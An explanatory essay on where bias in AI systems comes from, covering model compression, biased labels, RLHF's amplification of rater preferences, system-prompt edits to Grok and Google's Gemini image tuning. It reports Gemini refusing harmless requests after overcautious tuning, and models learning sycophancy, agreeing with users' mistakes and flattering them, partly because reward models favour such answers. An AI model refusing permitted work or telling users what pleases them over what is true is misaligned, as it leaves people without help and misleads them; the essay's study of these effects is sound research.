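Developers usually check that a compressed model is still accurate on average, but an average can hide losses among people who are rare in the data. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the cases, accuracy could fall by 20 percentage points for that group and by only 0.2 points overall. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers barely changed their overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed their performance on under-represented features.

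Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten language models in five ways each and compared 5.1 million answers on tests of stereotyping, toxic language and unequal treatment. On one set of conversations, 21 per cent of the answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Answers were most likely to switch when the model's confidence in them had been low before compression. This makes sense because rounding the model's numbers shifts all of its probabilities slightly, which is enough to reverse a near-tie but not a confident answer. The 4-bit versions changed their behaviour four to six times as often as the 8-bit versions.

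Within a single model, bias could rise by as much as 18.6 per cent for one group and fall by 14.1 per cent for another, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the total. Hua and colleagues could not predict which groups would see bias rise, and the pattern differed between families of models. Their results therefore don't show that rare groups always suffer most, which the earlier work on images might suggest.

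Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that compression slightly increased stereotypes and unfair decisions in generated text but made it less toxic. It generally did not widen the gaps between groups, except in tests of fairness. The effects varied greatly between models. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.1 to 3-bit numbers, its score for stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0, while Qwen2.5's stayed at 2.2. Compression this severe also damaged Llama's general performance, reducing its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63 to 43 per cent.

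Designers can account for bias when they compress a model. Standard methods round the model's weights so that the compressed version differs as little as possible from the original. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a constraint that discourages unequal stereotyping by gender, race and religion.

### Does every case still need uneven data?

Defenders of the data view can answer that none of these choices would do harm in a world without imbalances between groups. Predicting cost would be a fine way to find sick patients if Black and white patients received the same care. Guessing the majority answer creates bias only when there is a majority, and the advert's bias depended on unequal prices. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM in 2021 that "in some ways models are just a mirror of the data". If any good system will find the same patterns, redesigning it may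 achieve little.

The premise is mostly true, but the conclusion does not follow. When the health researchers changed the prediction target but kept the same patients and records, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled. That result does not fit the mirror metaphor. The unequal records and the choice of target were both causes, and changing either one would have changed who received help.

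Data can also be uneven without being faulty. Stinson discusses k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups by placing a few centres as close to the points as possible overall. It works rather like choosing sites for two clinics on a long road. Suppose 100 patients live at kilometre 0, another 100 at kilometre 10, and five at kilometre 25. To minimise total travel, the planner puts the clinics at 0 and 10, and the five remote patients travel 15 kilometres each. To make the longest journey as short as possible, the planner puts them at 5 and 25, and nobody travels more than five kilometres. The planner's map is accurate in both cases, and further surveying would not help the planner decide which aim to adopt.

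Commentators attribute some biases to design on weaker evidence. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test in which the researcher Sam Rickman swapped only the gendered words in 617 real care records and asked language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the same problems differently for men and women, while Meta's Llama 3 did not. The article concludes that the bias reflected one model's training choices. But the two companies also trained on different text, so the comparison cannot show whether design or data caused the difference.

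Hooker's hope that design changes will be less burdensome than data collection is only partly borne out. The rule that corrected the cooking predictions required labels for which pictures showed women, and a fairer version of k-means requires labels for who belongs to which group. These are the same labels that make data fixes expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues did not need race to train their better predictor, but they could not have discovered that it was better without the hospital's records of race.

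## The view that trainers' judgements are a source of bias

Once a designer has decided what a system should predict, it still needs examples of correct predictions, and these are often people's judgements. A radiologist grades an X-ray, a moderator marks a comment as toxic, or a rater picks the better of two answers. Training treats each judgement as correct. If the people judging share a tendency, such as overlooking one kind of injury or preferring answers that flatter them, the system will learn it too. On this view, the remedy is to ask other people or to ask a different question.

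### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Black patients in the United States with arthritic knees tend to report worse pain than other patients, even when radiologists consider their knees equally damaged. This could be because something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the same damage hurt more, or because the radiologists' grades miss some of the damage. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer from the study of health software, published a test of both explanations.

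They had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. Each X-ray came with a radiologist's grade on the standard five-step scale and the patient's own pain score. They trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in its training data.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9 per cent of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's scores accounted for 43 per cent. The grades and scores were based on the same images, but the network had learned from patients' judgements of their own pain. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the standard grades may overlook features of injured knees that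 cause pain.

The researchers checked whether the network explained more of the racial gap in pain only because its scores were finer than the five-step grades. They sorted its scores into five groups, and it still explained more of the gap than the grades did. It also predicted pain better than the grades within each racial group, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race. However, its scores explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 per cent for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it used.

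The study also partly supports the data view. When the researchers removed every Black patient from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. Diversity clearly helped, but the first result shows that using the patients' judgement helped even without Black patients in the training set.

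The grades are statistically biased if they consistently miss painful damage. They could also lead to unfair treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a new knee. In a simulation, replacing the grades with the network's scores raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11 to 22 per cent. The researchers estimated eligibility and did not observe surgeons' actual decisions.

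Developers still have a practical reason to train on the radiologists' opinions. Every hospital's image archive holds X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays with records of patients' pain are much harder to find, according to slides about the study published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A developer who trained a network to match the readings could report high accuracy and never notice what the readings left out. The radiologists may not have been careless, either. Researchers developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations, so a radiologist could apply it correctly and still miss damage that is more common in other patients.

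### From a rater's choice to a reward

Chatbot trainers rarely have a separate measure, like the patient's pain score, to check raters' judgements against. When a rater prefers one poem to another, that preference is both the label and the only measure of which poem is better.

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers fit these scores to the raters' choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

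P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will win half the time. An answer with a one-point lead should win 73 per cent of the time, and one with a two-point lead 88 per cent. Conversely, if raters choose a over b in a proportion p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(p/(1 − p)).

Random mistakes do little harm to this method. If a rater sometimes clicks the wrong button, p moves closer to one half and the gap narrows, but the better answer still scores higher. Mistakes that raters share are more serious. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* with a puzzle about a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in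 the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although the first group is part of the second. If most raters make this mistake, the formula gives the wrong answer the higher score, and more ratings will only entrench the error in the reward model. The paper's experiments used simulated biased raters, so they do not show how often real raters make such mistakes.

Training then adjusts the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. It seeks the model π that maximises

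average r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_base),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The starting model is π_base, which in practice has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already. The number β sets the weight on staying close to it, so a small β lets the scores change the model more. This problem has an exact solution:

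π(y|x) is proportional to π_base(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

So the trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

### How a 60 per cent preference can become 98 per cent

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story and the model can give two equally good answers, one more flattering than the other. If raters pick the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405.

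If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would then give the flattering one 98 per cent of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the plainer answer.

The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the model would flatter 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters wanted. This rises to 69 per cent with β = 0.5 and 88 per cent with β = 0.2. The picture classifiers that guessed "woman" for too many cooks also turned a majority into near-unanimity, but they did so because training rewarded correct guesses. Here nobody has made a factual error, and each rater may have given an honest opinion.

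The 98 per cent figure illustrates how strong the effect could be, but it was not measured in any chatbot, and the calculation behind it simplifies training in three ways. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, though real training stops short of it. It allows only two answers, while a real model chooses among a vast number that differ in many ways at once. It also assumes that the reward model fits the raters perfectly. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and may weaken or exaggerate the raters' preference.

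The effect also depends on how often the model gave the flattering answer before training. If it did so only 1 per cent of the time, the same factor of 58 would raise this to 37 per cent. If it began at 0.1 per cent, it would end at about 5 per cent. A small preference for flattery therefore has little effect on a model that almost always gives the correct answer, but it could make one that gives each answer about equally often choose the flattering answer nearly every time.

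### When training favours agreement with a mistake

The two answers in the example were equally good. When the user is wrong, sycophancy does more harm, and raters' preference for agreement conflicts with their preference for the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which preference prevails.

They pair answers that agree with the user's mistake with answers that correct it. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that preference, and then average the log-odds over all pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model can fit the raters' choices, agreement earns a higher reward on average, and light training makes the model more sycophantic. If the average is negative, light training makes the model less sycophantic.

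This average can differ from a simple count of wins. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. Nine are plausible and win 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1 per cent. The agreeing answers win 54 per cent of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09 because the absurd answer loses so often. Very light training would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

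Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect can reverse as training gets stronger, because the highest-scoring answers count for more and more. In this example, with β = 0.1, the absurd answer disappears and each plausible one becomes 58 times as likely relative to the correction. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 98 per cent of the time after it. Raters who firmly reject absurd flattery may therefore give little protection against plausible flattery.

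Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models for this bias. They took questions from factual tests and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that did not, then compared the average scores. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user's error had the higher average.

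To see whether the tilt changes behaviour, they had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. A learned reward can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, and on most of these questions it moved the model towards the truth. Because the experiment started from finished reward models, it could not establish how much of the tilt came from raters and how much from what those models had learned before being trained on any ratings.

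### What raters reward: agreement

The classic evidence that raters like agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness, and used a language model to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then measured how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

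No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. With β = 0.1, however, the formula turns even a 56 per cent preference into odds of about 11 to 1.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model behind the assistant Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This often-quoted figure comes from an uneven comparison, because the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections did not explain why the user was wrong. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but they scored lower 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to choose explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated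 the misconceptions themselves, but some may have believed them. Others may have been fooled, because the researchers did not let the workers look anything up.

Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways during reinforcement learning. It more often praised work the user said they liked, and it more often repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, it repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons cannot be its only source.

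A weakness of this research is that agreeing with the user is often right. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the better answer will agree. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that did not. They took answers from three public collections of human comparisons and graded them on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For each collection, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which raters chose the more agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

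| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters for HH-RLHF, the collection from which Sharma and colleagues drew their pairs, preferred agreement overall, but much more strongly when the user had a fact right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Visitors to Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, preferring agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral question or a dispute with another person. Annotators for Community Alignment hardly favoured agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that people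 generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models.

They are probably right about raters in general, but even a weak preference is a concern because training could magnify it. In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60 per cent in the worked example, and 52 per cent in the third. With β = 0.1, the formula would raise these to about 97 and 73 per cent. These figures aren't forecasts, because the answers also differed in quality and it was right to agree with many of the users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the comparisons, so nobody yet knows how far training would magnify these preferences. They do warn that if a collection contains many valid claims, raters could reward agreement for good reasons and a model could still learn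 to favour agreement because it is rewarded.

Some critics go further and blame the question that developers ask raters. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that "which response is better?" reduces everything a rater cares about to one choice, and that agreement with the user persists because it closely resembles quality. On this account, no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. The results from Community Alignment count against a claim this strong, because its annotators also chose the answer they preferred, yet they slightly disfavoured agreement with invalid moral claims. The size of the problem seems to depend on who compares the answers and under what conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' emotional state may be one of those conditions.

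It is also unclear why a rater would reward agreement with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agreement may seem kinder, or that the rater may share the user's mistaken belief. A rater who shares the belief thinks the answer is true, so an instruction to avoid flattery would make no difference.

### What raters reward: familiar wording

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, though the model it was trained from would have offered more variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to what they call typicality bias, a preference among raters for text that feels familiar. Psychologists have long known that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

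To test the idea, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a collection in which annotators had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness. As a measure of familiarity, they used the probability that a base model gave to the text, since such a model has learned what people usually write. They assumed that

reward = true quality + α·log π_base(y|x) + noise,

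so a positive α means that raters give extra credit for familiar wording. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

With this reward, the solution to the training problem becomes

π(y|x) is proportional to π_base(y|x)^γ·exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When many answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so familiarity determines which ones the model favours. If α and β are equal, then γ = 2, and a joke that was three times as likely as another before training becomes nine times as likely afterwards. As β shrinks, the gap grows quickly until the model tells only the most predictable joke. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95 per cent of the time and Texas in nearly all other cases.

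This tendency towards the conventional could lead to unfair treatment of a group, even though it is neither a factual error nor a slant on a contested question, because the most familiar way to portray a nurse or a criminal may be a stereotype.

Zhang and colleagues matched their pairs on correctness but not on clarity, and familiar wording is often clearer, so some of the credit that raters gave it may have been deserved. Other research does link the loss of variety to training on preferences, the stage that uses raters' judgements. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After training on preferences, a model's answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test of truthfulness. But the same paper also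 reports a case unrelated to raters' taste, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Raters can even reward a particular phrase. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the spread of contrasts such as "rather than" in language technology papers. In three of four collections of comparisons between answers, those that used the phrase were more likely to win, and the effect was strongest in the two collections with human raters. Four reward models all scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it, and the increase was largest for clauses that annoyed at least one reader. The effect in any one comparison was modest, and the analysis of the collections controlled only for length, so the winning answers may have been better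 in other ways.

### What raters reward: confidence, length and lists

Raters can easily mistake confidence for knowledge, even though an answer that admits doubt may be more accurate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites a study by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A model that learns from such ratings will tend to overstate what it knows, which is bias in the statistical sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that chatbots invent authors and journals when they lack a source because raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, but it does not measure how often raters do this.

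More detailed evidence on length and layout suggests that reward models exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several popular reward models. Human annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none.

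The researchers then rewrote answers so that two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12). A reward model trained on the 2,500 comparisons and others like them was more likely to choose it (a correlation of +0.36). On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

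Lists and flattery were exceptions. People and reward models liked lists about equally, and both split roughly evenly between the flattering and plain versions of an answer. This result may understate the appeal of flattery in ordinary use, because the flattery in the rewritten answers was very heavy-handed. For example, one answer praised the user for an "insightful question" about the benefits of exercise.

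These findings suggest that the raters are not the only source of the bias. The annotators' original choices leaned only slightly towards jargon, which may have come with other things they valued, such as detail. The reward model did not separate jargon from these qualities and learned to reward jargon itself. Its design amplified a slight pattern in the raters' judgements, as in the earlier case of the two language models that began to write longer answers with more bold text. Correcting the reward model can therefore reduce the bias even if the raters' judgements stay the same.

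It may not be clear that a preference for a particular layout is a bias to correct. Many people find lists easier to read, and a developer who gives them lists is giving them what they want. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a website where the French government collects the public's comparisons of chatbots, and acknowledges that the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything. A preference for lists is a bias only relative to some other standard, such as how much readers remember afterwards, and raters are seldom asked to apply one.

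### Does it matter when answers can be checked?

The main reply to this view is that many tasks leave little room for a rater's taste. When an automatic test or a proof checker decides the reward, an answer gains nothing by pleasing a rater. Shapira and colleagues also distinguish such tasks from those where raters' preferences shape the reward. If an automatic check rewards bad answers, it has a fault that somebody can find and fix, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters prefer. Developers of reasoning systems already rely heavily on automatic checks, so raters may have less influence over newer models than they had over the assistants of 2023.

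The reply holds only where a developer uses the check. Shapira and colleagues found a tilt towards agreement on questions from factual tests with known answers. The reward models favoured errors on some of these questions because they had learned from preferences, through a process that never compared the answers with the facts. Similarly, a crowdworker who can't look anything up is judging how convincing an answer is, even if the correct answer is in an encyclopedia.

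The answers that developers accept as correct may also be someone else's earlier judgements. A network that matched the radiologists' grades on every knee would get a perfect test score and still miss the damage that the grades left out. In medicine, hiring or content moderation, the answer key usually consists of experts' or annotators' opinions, whereas a proof checker in mathematics does not rely on anyone's earlier judgement.

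Other tasks have no answer key. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the reasons annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. Some prompts are vague, and each answer follows a reasonable reading. Annotators may also prefer different layouts or disagree about whether the model should have refused the request. HelpSteer2, a widely used collection of ratings, normally leaves out the examples with the most disagreement, so a reward model trained on it may not reflect that disagreement.

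The tasks most exposed to raters' taste are therefore creative writing, comments on a user's own work, personal and moral advice, decisions about when to refuse, and the tone and length of almost any answer, including the explanation that accompanies correct code. Answers to contested political questions are also exposed. If 55 per cent of raters prefer an answer that leans towards one side, the formula with β = 0.1 turns an even split in the model's answers into 88 per cent for that side. None of the raters would have intended so strong a slant, and its direction would depend on which people the developer hired.

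## The view that the people who write the rules decide the slant

Raters usually judge answers by guidelines as well as their own taste. The guidelines often come with sample answers that the developer has already marked as good or bad, and the developer can discard ratings that depart from them. On this view, raters mainly apply the guidelines, and whoever wrote them chose the chatbot's slant on contested questions. CBS News describes the guidelines as detailed manuals of the developers' preferred ethical stances. This would explain how two companies could hire from the same pool of crowdworkers and end up with chatbots with different political leanings.

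A guideline can have a large effect even if it decides few ratings. Suppose raters' own politics would split them evenly between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, but a rule requires them to choose the right-leaning one in one comparison out of five. The right-leaning answer then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of the time. Under the RLHF formula with β = 0.1, the trained model would give that answer 98 per cent of the time, given the same simplifications as in the flattery example.

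### What xAI told its tutors

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which calls its trainers "tutors". In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described the training document that new tutors had to review and quoted some of the seven current and former employees its reporter interviewed.

The document set out ten principles, such as "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". Few people would object to most of them, but the slant is easier to see in the sample answers. When a user asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document marked this as a violation because the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". Another answer failed because it listed the government's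 measures at the US border without mentioning the government's critics. Not every example leaned right. One answer called the "one-drop rule" (the old American doctrine that any Black ancestor makes a person Black) antiquated, and the document described that answer as "a shining example of what Grok should be".

A tutor who believes that racism is systemic can apply the rule about "however" as easily as one who doesn't. The rule writers have turned an opinion into something anyone can spot on the page. According to this view, that is how slant enters the ratings regardless of the tutors' own politics.

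The document also listed "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" as things for tutors to look out for. In late 2024 xAI started a separate project on "political neutrality", in which workers challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism and trained it not to use terms like LGBTQ+ unprompted. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs. Another worker, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work".

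One worker thought xAI's process for training tutors was designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. If so, the company was choosing its raters as well as its rules, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. It is also unclear how unusual the document was. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies like OpenAI and Meta train their chatbots on polarising issues.

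### How instructions shape what trainers produce

Researchers have measured this influence more directly in non-political tasks. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written after reading a few sample questions. On average, 73 per cent of the samples for a dataset shared one pattern of wording, and so did about 61 per cent of the questions the workers wrote. In a dataset about the duration of events, every sample used "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the workers' questions.

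To check whether "how long" was simply the natural way to ask, the researchers collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing workers any samples. The dominant wording became much less common. They also trained models only on questions with the dominant wording. The smaller models averaged 56 on test questions with that wording and 42 on the rest, while the larger models fell only from 54.5 to 50.

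This is statistical error rather than political slant, and the crowdworkers wrote questions, whereas xAI's tutors rated answers. But the tutors also learned their task from a handful of samples, so they could plausibly have picked up habits the same way.

Even the layout of a task can affect how a model labels text. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven language models on labelling 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 task designs with the same definitions. Among other things, the designs varied whether the models judged the two categories together, which came first, and whether the models also had to state their confidence. As the title indicates, the labels were reliable but depended on the design.

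### Instructions that bypass the trainers

A developer can also change a chatbot without involving trainers, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Editing the prompt is quick and cheap because nobody has to retrain the model.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to *How to prevent woke AI*, a series of essays on politics in chatbots. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded that, whatever values their training data contains, models "express what their creators tell them to".

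*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI also allowed Grok to be "politically incorrect". Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then restored it on 15 July.

The New York Times tested the effect of these edits, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok using system prompts from different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but with the 6 July prompt it said the left had been.

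By 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third of the questions, mostly those on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

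The reporters recreated the older versions by swapping prompts, so the tutors' work can't explain the changes. The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. The tutors' ratings presumably helped train that version too and may have shifted its answers somewhat, but most of the slant the public saw in the summer of 2025 seems to have come from a few sentences in the prompt.

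The shift to the left is some evidence against the view that rule writers decide the slant, because Musk was publicly complaining that Grok was too "woke". An instruction to distrust the media does not include a position on abortion, so the model's position probably comes from its earlier training. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, researchers attribute chatbots' usual left-leaning slant to training data with a global perspective and to training that encourages "kind and fair" responses.

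Grok also favoured its owner's opinions when no known rule required it to. In July 2025 users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions, although its prompt reportedly told it to search for sources representing all parties. The programmer Simon Willison thought a chain of inferences had led the model to check Musk's views, according to Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*.

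### Tests of Grok in 2026

An xAI spokesperson told Fox News in 2026 that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen policy questions and limited each answer to 30 words. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers were wholly left-leaning than right-leaning.

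The Post also tested Arya, a model that the right-wing social media site Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. If writing the rules were enough to decide the slant, Arya should have given right-leaning arguments more often.

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked AI models which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and required them to name one. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 per cent of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Neither model was just following local opinion, since Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. OpenAI objected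 that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Much of Grok's slant in this test may have come from its web searches. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 per cent of its answers, and when the researchers switched off web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. They also noticed that some of Grok's requests included additional instructions they could not read, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Somebody at the company may therefore have written a rule that produced the result, but the study can't establish that.

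Determined rule writers can evidently shift a chatbot's political slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Rule writers have much less control over the position a chatbot ends up taking on any particular issue.

### Google's correction for another bias

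Google had run into a similar problem in February 2024 with the image generator in its Gemini app. Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* explains that image generators without filters are more likely to show lighter-skinned men when a user asks for a person. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that users soon found it drew America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, and that critics including Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

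Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Showing a range of faces makes sense when a user asks for a football player without saying which one, but the same rule produces an error when the user asks for the Founding Fathers, because that request has a factual answer. Google's staff wrote the rule to correct an unfair pattern in who appears in pictures, and did not foresee the historically inaccurate images that made it notorious. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, told Business Insider that he saw xAI's training method as a reaction against companies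 like Google.

### A definition of neutral based on approval

If rule writers have this much influence, they need some idea of what a neutral answer would be. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, as many people as possible on each side of a controversial question should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on each side. Stray based the idea partly on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, in which the test is whether the parties to a dispute can agree that an article presents their views fairly.

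Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned this into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier that minimises

|s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

They then recruited 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, some of them angry. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The default answers came from models with minimal instructions, and the balanced answer gave each side one short paragraph.

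| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but both groups liked the balanced answers better, which is why the definition needs the frontier. Grok's approval was also even only on average. Its answers on abortion were much more popular with liberals, and its answers on deportation were much more popular with conservatives. The balanced answer came closest to the standard on 60 per cent of the issues.

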